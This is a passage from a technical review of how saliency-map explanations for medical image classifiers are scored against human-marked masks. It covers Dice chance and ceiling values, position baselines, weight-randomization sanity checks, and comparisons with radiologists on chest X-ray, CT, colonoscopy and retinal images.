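Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in a feature map separately. ScoreCAM weights the feature maps without using gradients. The figures pass the consistency check from the previous section. For example, a mean IoU of 0.259 allows a mean Dice of up to 0.411.

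The overlap of 0.384 is close to a best case for Grad-CAM++ on these scans. A doctor with a new patient has no mask, so the software could not use one to choose the threshold, and the overlap would probably be lower. The size of the drop is unclear because the results include only the scores at the best threshold. The procedure used by Nguezet and colleagues needs a mask for every scan it segments, yet they recommend segmentation from saliency maps for clinics where masks are scarce, on the grounds that it needs no additional segmentation data.

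The network also needed masks for training. It had one output for the type of tumour and another for its outline, both using the same underlying features, and a loss based on Dice penalized errors in the outline. Nguezet and colleagues calculated the saliency maps from the classification output alone, so that gradients from the outline would not mix with them. But the shared features had already been trained on masks showing where tumours lie. An ordinary classifier trained only on labels might produce maps that overlap less with the masks.

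Grad-CAM++'s lead over the other two methods is more credible than its absolute score, because all three used the same network and the same threshold search. But the search compares each method at its best. It helps most with methods whose ideal threshold varies widely from scan to scan, and these would lose the most if a doctor had to use one fixed threshold.

The choice of threshold does not always matter this much. In their chest X-ray benchmark, Saporta and colleagues found no significant difference between Otsu's method and thresholds tuned on validation data. This is reassuring about those two rules on those images, and would make sense if the maps were too coarse or misplaced for any reasonable threshold to give good overlap. It doesn't justify the search by Nguezet and colleagues, because neither rule in the benchmark used the test masks.

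### Scores that need no cut

Thresholding a heatmap discards the difference between a faintly warm pixel and a very hot one, and people use that difference. Zhao and colleagues asked participants whether Grad-CAM maps lined up with an object in an image. The answers depended on whether participants saw the maps as yes-or-no regions, contour lines or full heatmaps. Participants were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. The Dice score of a thresholded region is therefore an uncertain guide to how people would judge the full heatmap.

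Several scores need no threshold. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel of the map lies inside the mask. The grid scores a hit because its highest value, 20, is in the mask, and it still does after squaring the scores or adding a border. But the pointing game ignores every other pixel, so a map with its peak on the lesion and almost all of its remaining heat on a chest tube also scores a hit. Kim and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any comparison of a saliency map with an expected region, including comparisons by IoU.

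Mass in mask is the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside the mask. In the grid it is 58/80 = 0.725. Kim and colleagues prefer this score, which they call Attribution Focus Level, and illustrate why with two objects. The map gives each pixel of object A a score of 1, each pixel of object B a score of 0.8 and the background almost nothing. The classifier relies on A, so the area-matched cut keeps only as many pixels as A has. The IoU is 1 for A and 0 for B, which leaves out the saliency on B. The mass is 0.75 for A and 0.24 for B, which shows that a substantial part of the saliency is on the wrong object. In their experiments with simple classifiers, the mass on the relevant object fell as more objects appeared in an image, while the IoU hardly changed.

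The score can also use masks of whole organs. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) combined Grad-CAM with outlines of the lungs and heart to measure how much of the evidence for a finding lay inside and outside the lungs. This is a looser test than overlap with a lesion, since a map can lie entirely inside the lungs and still miss the disease.

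Mass in mask has weaknesses too. It doesn't require the map to cover the lesion, so a map with all its saliency on one lesion pixel would score 1. It also depends on contrast, and squaring the scores in the grid raises it from 0.725 to 0.85. A faint background can lower the score a lot because it covers so many pixels. Suppose a 320 × 320 X-ray has a 1,000-pixel lesion with a saliency of 1 everywhere, and the rest of the image has 0.01. Thresholding at half the maximum gives a Dice of 1, but the mass in mask is just under 0.5. If a map has negative scores, the researcher must also decide whether to drop them or use their absolute values.

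The area under the precision-recall curve, which Arun and colleagues used for their pneumothorax maps, takes every possible threshold into account. The software calculates the precision and recall of the region each threshold produces, plots these pairs as a curve, and measures the area beneath it. The grid scores about 0.86 by the usual stepwise calculation, and its closeness to the best Dice is a coincidence. One drawback is that the score doesn't describe any particular region that a doctor could look at. Another is that, when each image has its own curve, the score depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map that barely distinguishes the lesion from the background gets the same score as one that distinguishes them sharply, provided that both rank the pixels in the same order.

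Because these scores respond to different features of a map, they can rank the same maps differently. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, for example, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) added simulated noise to brain CT scans of stroke patients and gave the scans to a classifier either directly or after a second network had removed noise. For 242 slices with a visible lesion, they compared the Grad-CAM maps with the lesion masks. The table shows the heaviest and lightest of their five noise settings.

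| Noise | Input to the classifier | Pointing game hits | Mass in mask | Dice of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | Noisy slice | 3.7% | 0.065 | 0.150 |
| Heaviest | Denoised slice | 13.6% | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Lightest | Noisy slice | 28.1% | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| Lightest | Denoised slice | 2.1% | 0.040 | 0.008 |

Under the heaviest noise, denoising more than triples the pointing game hits but roughly halves the Dice score. Among slices without denoising, those with lighter noise have many more hits but a lower Dice score. Whether the maps appear to improve can therefore depend on which score a paper reports. Under the lightest noise, all three scores favour the noisy slices over the denoised ones.

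Ghosal and colleagues call the scores descriptive checks, not validated measures of localization or causal tests. That caution is warranted because the slices come from only ten patients and no record survives of what the classifier was originally trained to detect. Even the clear result under the lightest noise shows only that denoising changed which areas the maps highlighted, not that it removed the lesion from the image or that the classifier had relied on the lesion beforehand.

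## How mask size and position set the score

The threshold applied to a saliency map determines how much of the image the highlighted region covers. The sizes of this region and the human-marked mask together set the Dice coefficient expected by chance and the highest one possible. The usual position of lesions also affects the score, because a map can overlap them by highlighting that position whatever the image shows.

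### The chance score and the ceiling

If the reference mask covers a fraction p of the image, the thresholded map covers a fraction q, and their overlap covers a fraction o, then Dice is 2o/(p + q).

Suppose the map has no information about the lesion, so that its region is equally likely to include any pixel. Each mask pixel then has a probability q of being in the region, and the expected shared area is pq. Since p + q is the same wherever the region lands, the expected Dice is exactly

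chance = 2pq / (p + q)

The shared area can't exceed the area of the smaller region, so the highest possible Dice is

ceiling = 2 · min(p, q) / (p + q)

Dividing the chance score by the ceiling gives the larger of p and q. If the larger region fills 80% of the image, the chance score is 80% of the best possible score.

The chance score also rises with q, since its derivative with respect to q, 2p²/(p + q)², is always positive. A map with no information therefore scores highest when it marks the whole image, with a score of 2p/(1 + p). Lipton and colleagues proved the same result for the F1 score, showing that if a classifier gives every item the same probability, labeling every item positive maximizes expected F1, however rare the positives are.

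| Share of image in the mask (p) | Chance score of a top-20% map | Ceiling of a top-20% map | Score for marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.182 | 0.039 |

The first row could describe a mask of both lungs on a chest X-ray. Marking the whole image scores 0.571, which a reader might take for moderate success. The last row could describe a lesion mask. A top-20% map that covers the lesion completely scores only 0.182, less than a third of the score for the useless map that marks the whole X-ray.

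Even for a single mask, Dice can be higher for a useless map than for an informative one. Suppose the lungs fill 40% of the image and a top-20% map has 80% of its pixels inside them, twice the share expected by chance. Its Dice is 2 × 0.16/0.60 = 0.533, while a map that marks the whole image scores 0.571.

Results on real images support the chance formula. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026), a protocol for auditing saliency maps of colonoscopy images, included random heatmaps as a comparison. About 15% of the random saliency fell inside the polyps, which suggests that polyps filled about 15% of the frame on average. For a polyp of exactly that size and a top-20% map, the chance Dice corresponds to an IoU of about 0.095. The measured mean IoU was 0.083, and some shortfall is expected because the polyps varied in size.

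### One grid cell and a small nodule

The highest possible Dice score is especially low when the map is coarse and the finding is small. On a 320 × 320 X-ray, each cell of a 10 × 10 Grad-CAM grid covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A round nodule 10 pixels across has an area of about 79 pixels. If the map marks exactly the cell that contains the nodule, Dice is at most 2 × 79/(1,024 + 79) = 0.143, even though none of the other 99 cells would score higher.

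Bilinear enlargement makes the values peak at the centre of the cell and fall off smoothly around it, so a higher threshold can select a smaller region. That region surrounds the cell's centre wherever in the cell the nodule lies, so it fits the nodule only if the nodule is also at the centre.

Arun and colleagues suggest that this coarseness affected their own results. Grad-CAM ranked second among eight methods when the references were boxes around pneumonia, and the researchers recommend it for boxes rather than detailed outlines. Its smooth, wide hot spots fill a box well but extend past the edges of a pneumothorax.

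### Overlap from position alone

The chance formula assumes that the map's region has no systematic relation to where lesions lie, but lesions cluster in certain places. Pneumonia appears in the lungs, not in the black margin of the X-ray, and a polyp is often near the middle of a colonoscopy frame. A map made without using the image or the model can therefore score above the chance value by covering the places where lesions are common.

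Suppose every mask fills a fraction p of its image, and the same region, filling a fraction q, is marked on every image. The expected Dice is 2qm/(p + q), where m is the fraction of masks that include a given pixel, averaged over the region's pixels. If lesions are spread evenly, m equals p and the formula gives the chance score. When lesions cluster, a well-chosen region of the same size has a higher m and therefore a higher expected Dice.

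Suppose each lesion fills 2% of its image and every lesion lies somewhere in the same central fifth. Marking that fifth on every image gives m = 0.02/0.20 = 0.10 and a Dice of 0.182. This is five times the chance score and equals the ceiling for any top-20% map, including one computed from a classifier that relied only on the lesion.

The colonoscopy images show how strong this effect can be: a centred blob had a mean IoU of 0.253, against 0.126 for Grad-CAM.

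Position also matters along the length of a CT scan, which is a stack of slices. Some networks learn an attention weight for each slice, and researchers use these weights to find the slices that show disease. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) compared the weights with a bell curve centred on the middle slice. The curve was the same for every scan of a given length, yet on head scans with bleeding it located the affected slices better than any of the trained networks.

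*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) extended the comparison to other parts of the body. Its score is the probability that an affected slice gets more weight than an unaffected slice from the same scan, so chance is 0.5.

| Scans | Centred bell curve | Best existing network | Best network with their training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
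| Chest | 0.780 | 0.688 | 0.869 |
| Abdomen | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.663 |

The bell curve did better on head and chest scans and about equally well on abdominal scans, where affected slices are less concentrated in the middle. The last column shows that networks can outperform it. The training method for these networks encouraged the weights to form a bell shape but let its centre and width vary from scan to scan.

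### The average mask on chest X-rays

In medical imaging, the best-known comparison with a model-free baseline is a 2021 study by Arun and colleagues in a radiology journal. They used the pneumothorax X-rays and a second public collection with boxes around pneumonia. The test sets had 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

The eight saliency methods included plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, and a variant does the same with integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines the resulting map with a Grad-CAM map. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients.

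The baseline was a single heatmap, the average of all the masks in the training and validation sets, used for every test image. For pneumonia, a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, took the place of the U-Net. The scores below are again areas under the precision-recall curve, not Dice coefficients.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
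| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is the same heatmap for every patient, yet XRAI was the only method that beat it on either collection. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and the two guided methods did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four were significantly worse.

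The baseline also shows why we can't tell from XRAI's raw scores alone which condition it located better. XRAI scored more than twice as high for pneumonia as for pneumothorax, but so did the average mask, by an even larger factor. Boxes are simpler and more generous targets than outlines, as Arun and colleagues note. XRAI's lead over the average mask was smaller for pneumonia (0.054 against 0.082), but larger as a share of the gap between the average mask and the trained network (41% against 31%).

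### Overlap from a network that has learned nothing

The average mask ignores the image, so beating it shows only that a map responds to the image. The map may still depend little on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Its output looked much like the maps from some popular saliency methods and often highlighted parts of the object that seemed relevant to the prediction.

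They proposed the weight-randomization test to detect such maps:

1. Compute a saliency map from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Repeat this one layer or block at a time until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A random network can't diagnose anything. If its saliency maps closely resemble the trained network's, then the trained network's maps can't explain what that network learned in training.

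Arun and colleagues applied the test to their chest X-ray classifiers. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. For each method, they calculated the average SSIM between the trained network's maps of different X-rays, using 50 random pairs. A method passed if its maps from the fully random network were less similar to the original maps than this average.

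| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
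| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

XRAI localized best on both collections but failed on both. Some of the other results are too close to be strong evidence. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and plain gradients failed by 0.011, while the SSIM values varied by much more than these margins. XRAI's failure on pneumothorax, by 0.183, is much clearer.

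A likely reason is that XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image, and the boundaries of the lungs and ribs stay the same whatever the network's weights are. This would also help to explain why XRAI's maps were the most consistent of all eight methods when Arun and colleagues compared maps from separately trained networks. A method that mostly traces the image would also be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a method is good.

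Despite this failure, XRAI did respond to the network's weights. On both collections, its maps from the trained network overlapped the references significantly better than its maps from a random one. For SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients on pneumonia, the random network's maps overlapped the boxes better than the trained network's. Training had reduced these maps' agreement with the boxes, and may also have made them worse at locating the disease.

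An earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), randomized a pneumonia classifier layer by layer and measured the Dice overlap between its maps and the expert boxes at each stage. Grad-CAM's Dice fell considerably, but the scores of plain gradients, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI barely changed. Those three scores also changed little when the classifier was retrained on randomly flipped labels. For these methods, most of the Dice score evidently didn't depend on the classifier having learned to recognize pneumonia.

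The pattern also appears outside X-rays. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad maps peaked on the diseased part of the leaf more often than Grad-CAM maps did. But after the final classifier layer was randomized, the SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM.

### How far to trust the randomization test

A saliency method can easily pass a weight-randomization test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get very low SSIM values, because two independent noise patterns have nothing in common. Such maps would seem highly sensitive to the weights while explaining nothing. The thresholds that Arun and colleagues used offer some protection, because a noisy method's maps of different X-rays also have low similarity to each other.

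A faithful map can also fail the randomization test. When only the upper layers are randomized, the lower ones still filter the image as before. If they don't respond to a patch of background, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should give that patch low scores both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but better than several gradient methods when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The objection about lower layers applies less to XRAI's result, which comes from a network with every layer randomized.

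The choice of data and similarity measure also affects whether a method passes. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks but passed on the chest X-rays. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed there too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because it can stay high after randomization for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

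The test is best used to rule methods out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

### Correcting the score for size

The simplest correction is to print the chance score next to the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) did this for a randomization test on its own saliency method. The top 10% of pixels before and after randomization had an overlap of 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance (the chance formula gives 0.10 when p and q are both 0.10). Cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would have suggested that the maps had hardly changed.

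A researcher can also build chance into the score. One way is to divide the gain over chance by the largest gain that would be possible with a perfect match:

(D − chance) / (1 − chance) = 2(o − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to pixels. Another option is to divide the gain over chance by the largest gain possible for regions of these sizes, (D − chance)/(ceiling − chance). The table applies both methods to the earlier examples.

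| Map | Dice | Chance | Cohen's kappa | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, whole image marked | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0 | undefined |
| Lungs, top 20%, of which 80% inside | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.364 | 0.667 |
| Lesion, top 20%, fully covered | 0.182 | 0.036 | 0.151 | 1 |

Both corrections remove the advantage of marking the whole image. The lesion map still gets a lower kappa because of its size, whereas its share of possible gain is the maximum. But a map covering half the image would also get the maximum share if the lesion was inside it, so that score doesn't distinguish precise maps from vague ones. Neither score corrects for position. If lesions always lie in the same central fifth of the image, a fixed map of that fifth gets the same scores as the lesion map in the last row.

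Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, proposed a normalized Dice for segmentation. It multiplies the false positives of each image by

κ = (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − r) / r)

where r is a reference value, usually the average share of the image that lesions fill. False positives count for less when the lesion is smaller than average and for more when it is larger. They tested the score on brain scans of 59 patients with multiple sclerosis. The rank correlation between a U-Net's Dice and the amount of diseased tissue was 0.481, and with the normalized score it fell to 0.056.

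For a saliency map with no information, the normalized score is 2rq/(r + q), whatever the size of the mask. The score still rises with q, so such a map scores highest by marking everything. It also depends heavily on r. The top-20% map that covers a 2% lesion scores 0.182 if r is 0.02 and 0.547 if r is 0.10, so scores from papers with different reference values aren't comparable. Normalized Dice is not yet in wide use, according to *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025), which examines how differences in organ size between the sexes can distort Dice comparisons.

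Reporting results separately for small, medium and large lesions requires no new formula. Saporta and colleagues found that their saliency maps did worse on smaller findings. On colonoscopy images that the classifier was confident about, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco found that the peak of a centred blob missed 18.5% of large polyps and 76.1% of small ones. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that applies the gradients cell by cell instead of averaging them, missed 9.3% of large polyps and 6.5% of small ones. The two methods would have looked much more alike if only large polyps had been tested.

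Grouping by size doesn't remove the effect of position. In a statistical model of the same images that controlled for polyp size, the odds that a saliency map's peak missed the polyp rose by about 52% for each 0.10 increase in the polyp's normalized distance from the centre.

### Correcting the score for position

A researcher can test for the effect of position by moving the mask. Sliding it to every possible place in the image, wrapping around at the edges, gives any map an average Dice of exactly 2pq/(p + q), which the chance formula already gives. Sliding the mask only within the lungs is a harder test, because a map no longer gains an advantage by merely highlighting the lungs. But lesions can also cluster within the lungs, and this test doesn't correct for that.

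Shuffled masks deal with this by using the positions of real lesions. The researcher scores each map against its own patient's mask and then against other patients' masks. If a map has a Dice of 0.40 with its own mask and averages 0.33 with the others, only 0.07 of the score is specific to the patient. The other masks should be of similar size, or the difference will reflect size as well as position.

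Research on human gaze uses the same idea. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tests models that predict where people look in a picture. People look near the middle of almost any picture, so the paper's corrected score compares where they looked in one picture with where they looked in others.

Shuffling masks between patients can be too strict a correction if a disease always appears in the same place. Even a perfect map will then overlap other patients' masks almost as well as its own patient's, so the corrected score will be close to zero.

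The baseline that uses other patients' masks can also be too lenient, as can the average mask and every other baseline that ignores the image. A chest tube is usually on the same side as the pneumothorax it drains, so a map that highlights the tube may overlap its own patient's mask better than other patients' masks, even if the classifier never detected the pneumothorax.

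## What a human-marked region records

A reference mask records what a person marked when following an instruction. For CheXlocalize, Saporta and colleagues' collection of chest X-ray outlines, radiologists were told to outline pacemakers, tubes and stents but ignore the wires of heart monitors. If a classifier relied on a monitor wire, an accurate saliency map would highlight the wire and get a low Dice score. The same map would have scored higher if the radiologists had been told to outline the wires too. Correcting the score for size and position doesn't reveal this problem, because it comes from what the annotators were told to mark.

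### Five kinds of reference

Researchers compare saliency maps with at least five kinds of region. These regions are nearly the same for some findings, but they differ for an enlarged heart.

| Reference | What it records | For an enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion extent | All the tissue that looks abnormal | No separate lesion, so usually the whole heart |
| Organ outline | The organ, healthy or not | The whole heart |
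| Bounding box | A rectangle around the finding | The heart and some lung in the corners |
| Gaze | Where a reader looked | Wherever the reader looked, including during the search for other findings |
| Cited evidence | What a reader would point to as the reason | The side edges of the heart and of the chest cavity |

Radiologists commonly judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. On a standard frontal X-ray of an adult, a ratio above 0.5 suggests enlargement, so the same heart might count as normal in a wider chest. Measuring the ratio requires two edges of the heart and two of the chest wall. A heart outline contains only the heart's edges, plus a large interior that adds nothing to the measurement.

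The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Suppose a person outlines a heart that covers 14,000 pixels of an X-ray, and a saliency map marks four strips of 600 pixels each, one along each side of the heart and of the chest wall. Half of each heart strip lies inside the outline, so the shared area is 600 pixels and Dice is 2 × 600/(14,000 + 2,400) = 0.07. A map that marks exactly the outlined heart scores 1, although nobody could calculate the ratio from that region alone.

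Radiologists can also agree on where the heart is but disagree about whether it is enlarged. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had five radiologists read the same X-rays and draw ellipses around what they found. When at least two of them reported an enlarged heart, their ellipses had a mean IoU of 0.75. Their agreement on whether the heart was enlarged was only about 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected score for several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two numbers are on different scales, but the IoU leaves out radiologists who thought the heart was normal, so it can't reflect that disagreement.

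A high localization score for an enlarged heart is weak evidence about the classifier, because a network that could recognize a heart but not judge its size might score equally well. At the hospital that supplied the training data, Chapagai and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, compared with 48.7% of all findings.

For a pneumothorax, the lesion and the evidence for it are closer together. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists detect it partly by the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest, which is also where the air is. They left pneumonia out of their study because it is a clinical diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't make from the X-ray alone. A box labelled "pneumonia" can enclose the cloudy patch on the lung, but it leaves out other evidence for the diagnosis, such as fever or cough.

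### Boxes, gaze and written reasons

Even a perfect lesion map can score badly against a box. If a pneumothorax is a band 3 pixels wide and 100 long that runs diagonally across the image, the smallest upright box around it has about 5,300 pixels. A map that marks exactly the band gets a Dice of 0.11. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) includes a looser score that suits boxes better. The score is the share of boxes in which the salient region touches any clinically relevant part. However, a map can touch a box by accident, especially if the map is large.

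Mixing boxes and outlines also makes results hard to compare. Chapagai and colleagues reported Grad-CAM hit rates of 54.1% on a collection of X-rays marked with outlines, and 48.7% and 32.7% on two collections marked with boxes. A peak just outside a lesion can still be inside its box, so these differences partly reflect the type of reference.

Radiologists look at healthy tissue to rule things out, so their gaze does not mark only the evidence for a finding. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes while they dictated their reports, and compared the resulting gaze heatmaps with the ellipses. The mean correlation was 0.380, compared with 0.326 for a heatmap of average gaze over all the X-rays, adjusted to the position of each patient's chest. Most of the match therefore came from where radiologists usually look. Timing can make gaze more specific, since the radiologists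 were most likely to be looking inside a finding's ellipse about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it.

*A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (2025) uses the same dataset and applies the two references separately. It measures accuracy against the box around the abnormality, and explainability by how much of a predicted box lies within the area where the radiologist looked. In its example, a predicted box lies entirely within the gaze area and scores 1 for explainability, although its IoU with the abnormality's box is only about 0.27. The explainability score also doesn't penalize a large gaze area, so if a radiologist looked over the whole chest, any box in the chest would score 1.

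*CheXthought* (2026) collected readers' written reasoning about chest X-rays together with the regions they attended to. Across 56,248 pairs of readings, the regions had a mean IoU of 0.60. The median was 0.619 for X-rays with no finding and 0.604 for those with a pneumothorax. Readers agreed about as well when there was nothing to locate, so much of the overlap probably came from shared reading habits. The written reasoning had a mean similarity of 0.350 on a score that compares meaning. Some of that variation was in order, detail and style, but similar regions still don't establish that two readers reasoned alike.

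### Saliency maps against radiologists

Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, posted in 2021 and published in 2022, compared saliency maps with radiologists on ten findings, using a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. According to Stanford AIMI, which distributes CheXlocalize, two radiologists drew the reference outlines and three others outlined the same findings under the same instructions. The overlap between the three radiologists' outlines and the reference served as the human benchmark. These three also marked the most representative point of each finding, which allowed comparison with the hottest pixel of a saliency map.

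The seven saliency methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern in a layer's feature maps. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs. Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps over an ensemble of 30 networks and used Otsu's method to turn them into regions. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network design generally did best, so they compared this combination with the radiologists.

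| Measure | Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Mean IoU, all ten findings | 24.0% lower |
| Mean IoU, lung lesions | 76.2% lower |
| Mean IoU, consolidation | 128.1% higher |
| Hit rate, all ten findings | 29.4% lower |
| Hit rate, lung lesions | 65.9% lower |

Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' on five findings and significantly higher on two, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

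The consolidation result is more informative about the reference than about Grad-CAM. An IoU can't exceed 1, so if Grad-CAM's was 2.281 times the radiologists', theirs was at most 0.44. Two groups of qualified radiologists, looking at the same X-rays and knowing that consolidation was present, outlined substantially different areas. Agreement was also low in the data from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, where radiologists who reported consolidation had a mean IoU of 0.36 to 0.37.

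Consolidation often has no sharp border, and differences in how much people outline could give Grad-CAM a higher IoU than a radiologist. If the reference outline has 10,000 pixels and another radiologist marks only the dense core, 2,000 pixels inside it, their IoU is 0.20. A Grad-CAM region of 12,000 pixels, 7,000 of them inside the reference, has an IoU of 7,000/15,000 = 0.47, which is 133% higher. If the small outline were the reference, the same Grad-CAM region could score at most 2,000/12,000 = 0.17. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM regions tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines. On hit rate, which doesn't depend on the extent of a region, Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists on any finding.

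They also related Grad-CAM's IoU to the size and shape of each finding. They rescaled size to run from 0 to 1 within each finding, so its coefficient of 0.566 is the predicted rise in IoU from the smallest example to the largest. The coefficient was −0.425 for elongation and −0.256 for irregular shape. Each regression used only one feature, so the results don't separate the effect of size from that of elongation. Part of the size effect may also arise because large masks have a higher IoU by chance.

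These comparisons cover only true positives, X-rays where both the reference and the method had marked the finding. The three benchmark radiologists knew the correct labels before they drew, whereas the classifier had to predict them, so this restriction keeps the classifier's mistakes out of the localization score. The results therefore describe only the maps of correct detections. A doctor looking at a new X-ray doesn't know whether the detection is correct, and a false alarm produces a heatmap too. For pneumothorax, the test set had only 11 positive examples.

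In a further analysis that included the classifier's mistakes, Saporta and colleagues found that IoU rose with the classifier's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Part of this correlation follows from their method, because they replaced a map with an empty region when the predicted probability was below a cutoff. They calculated the hit rate without that step and found that it correlated positively with confidence on four of the ten findings.

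### Many tiny lesions and two whole lungs

Two studies from August 2026 show how much a score can depend on the reference. Verma and colleagues used 49 retinal photographs that their classifier had correctly labelled as showing diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The expert masks covered four types of lesion, and many of the lesions were tiny. The table gives the mean Dice for each type and for all four together.

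| Lesion type | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Soft exudates (pale patches of nerve damage), 26 images | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| All lesions | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The classifier only decided whether retinopathy was present, so each method produced one heatmap per photograph, and Verma and colleagues compared it with every type of lesion. A map that marked all the haemorrhages and nothing else would get a 0 for exudates. The two methods had the same overall score, but Grad-CAM did best on haemorrhages and HiResCAM on hard exudates. With so few images, this difference may be due to chance.

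*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in 81 photographs from the same collection. Of 14 saliency methods, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the combined lesion mask best, and about equally well. But guided backpropagation mostly highlighted microaneurysms and haemorrhages, while SmoothGrad tended to highlight exudates and the optic disc and often marked blood vessels. A doctor would therefore learn different things from the two explanations.

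A low score on these photographs doesn't show that a map is wrong, either. One type of lesion can be enough for a correct diagnosis, but the combined mask includes all of them. If a classifier relied on lesions that made up a quarter of the marked area, a map of exactly those lesions would have a Dice of 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. Ayhan and colleagues trained five networks of the same design. All five classified one photograph correctly, but the maps of only two highlighted a soft exudate in it. Coarse maps may also lower scores, since each cell of the 16 × 16 heatmaps that Verma and colleagues used covered 196 pixels of the resized photograph.

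Ayhan and colleagues also examined retinal scans for fluid that indicates active macular degeneration. For large pockets of fluid, the maps usually marked the boundary and left the middle empty. That gap is an error when the map is compared with an expert mask of the whole pocket, although the boundary may be enough for a network to detect the fluid. The maps also highlighted the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which the experts had not marked.

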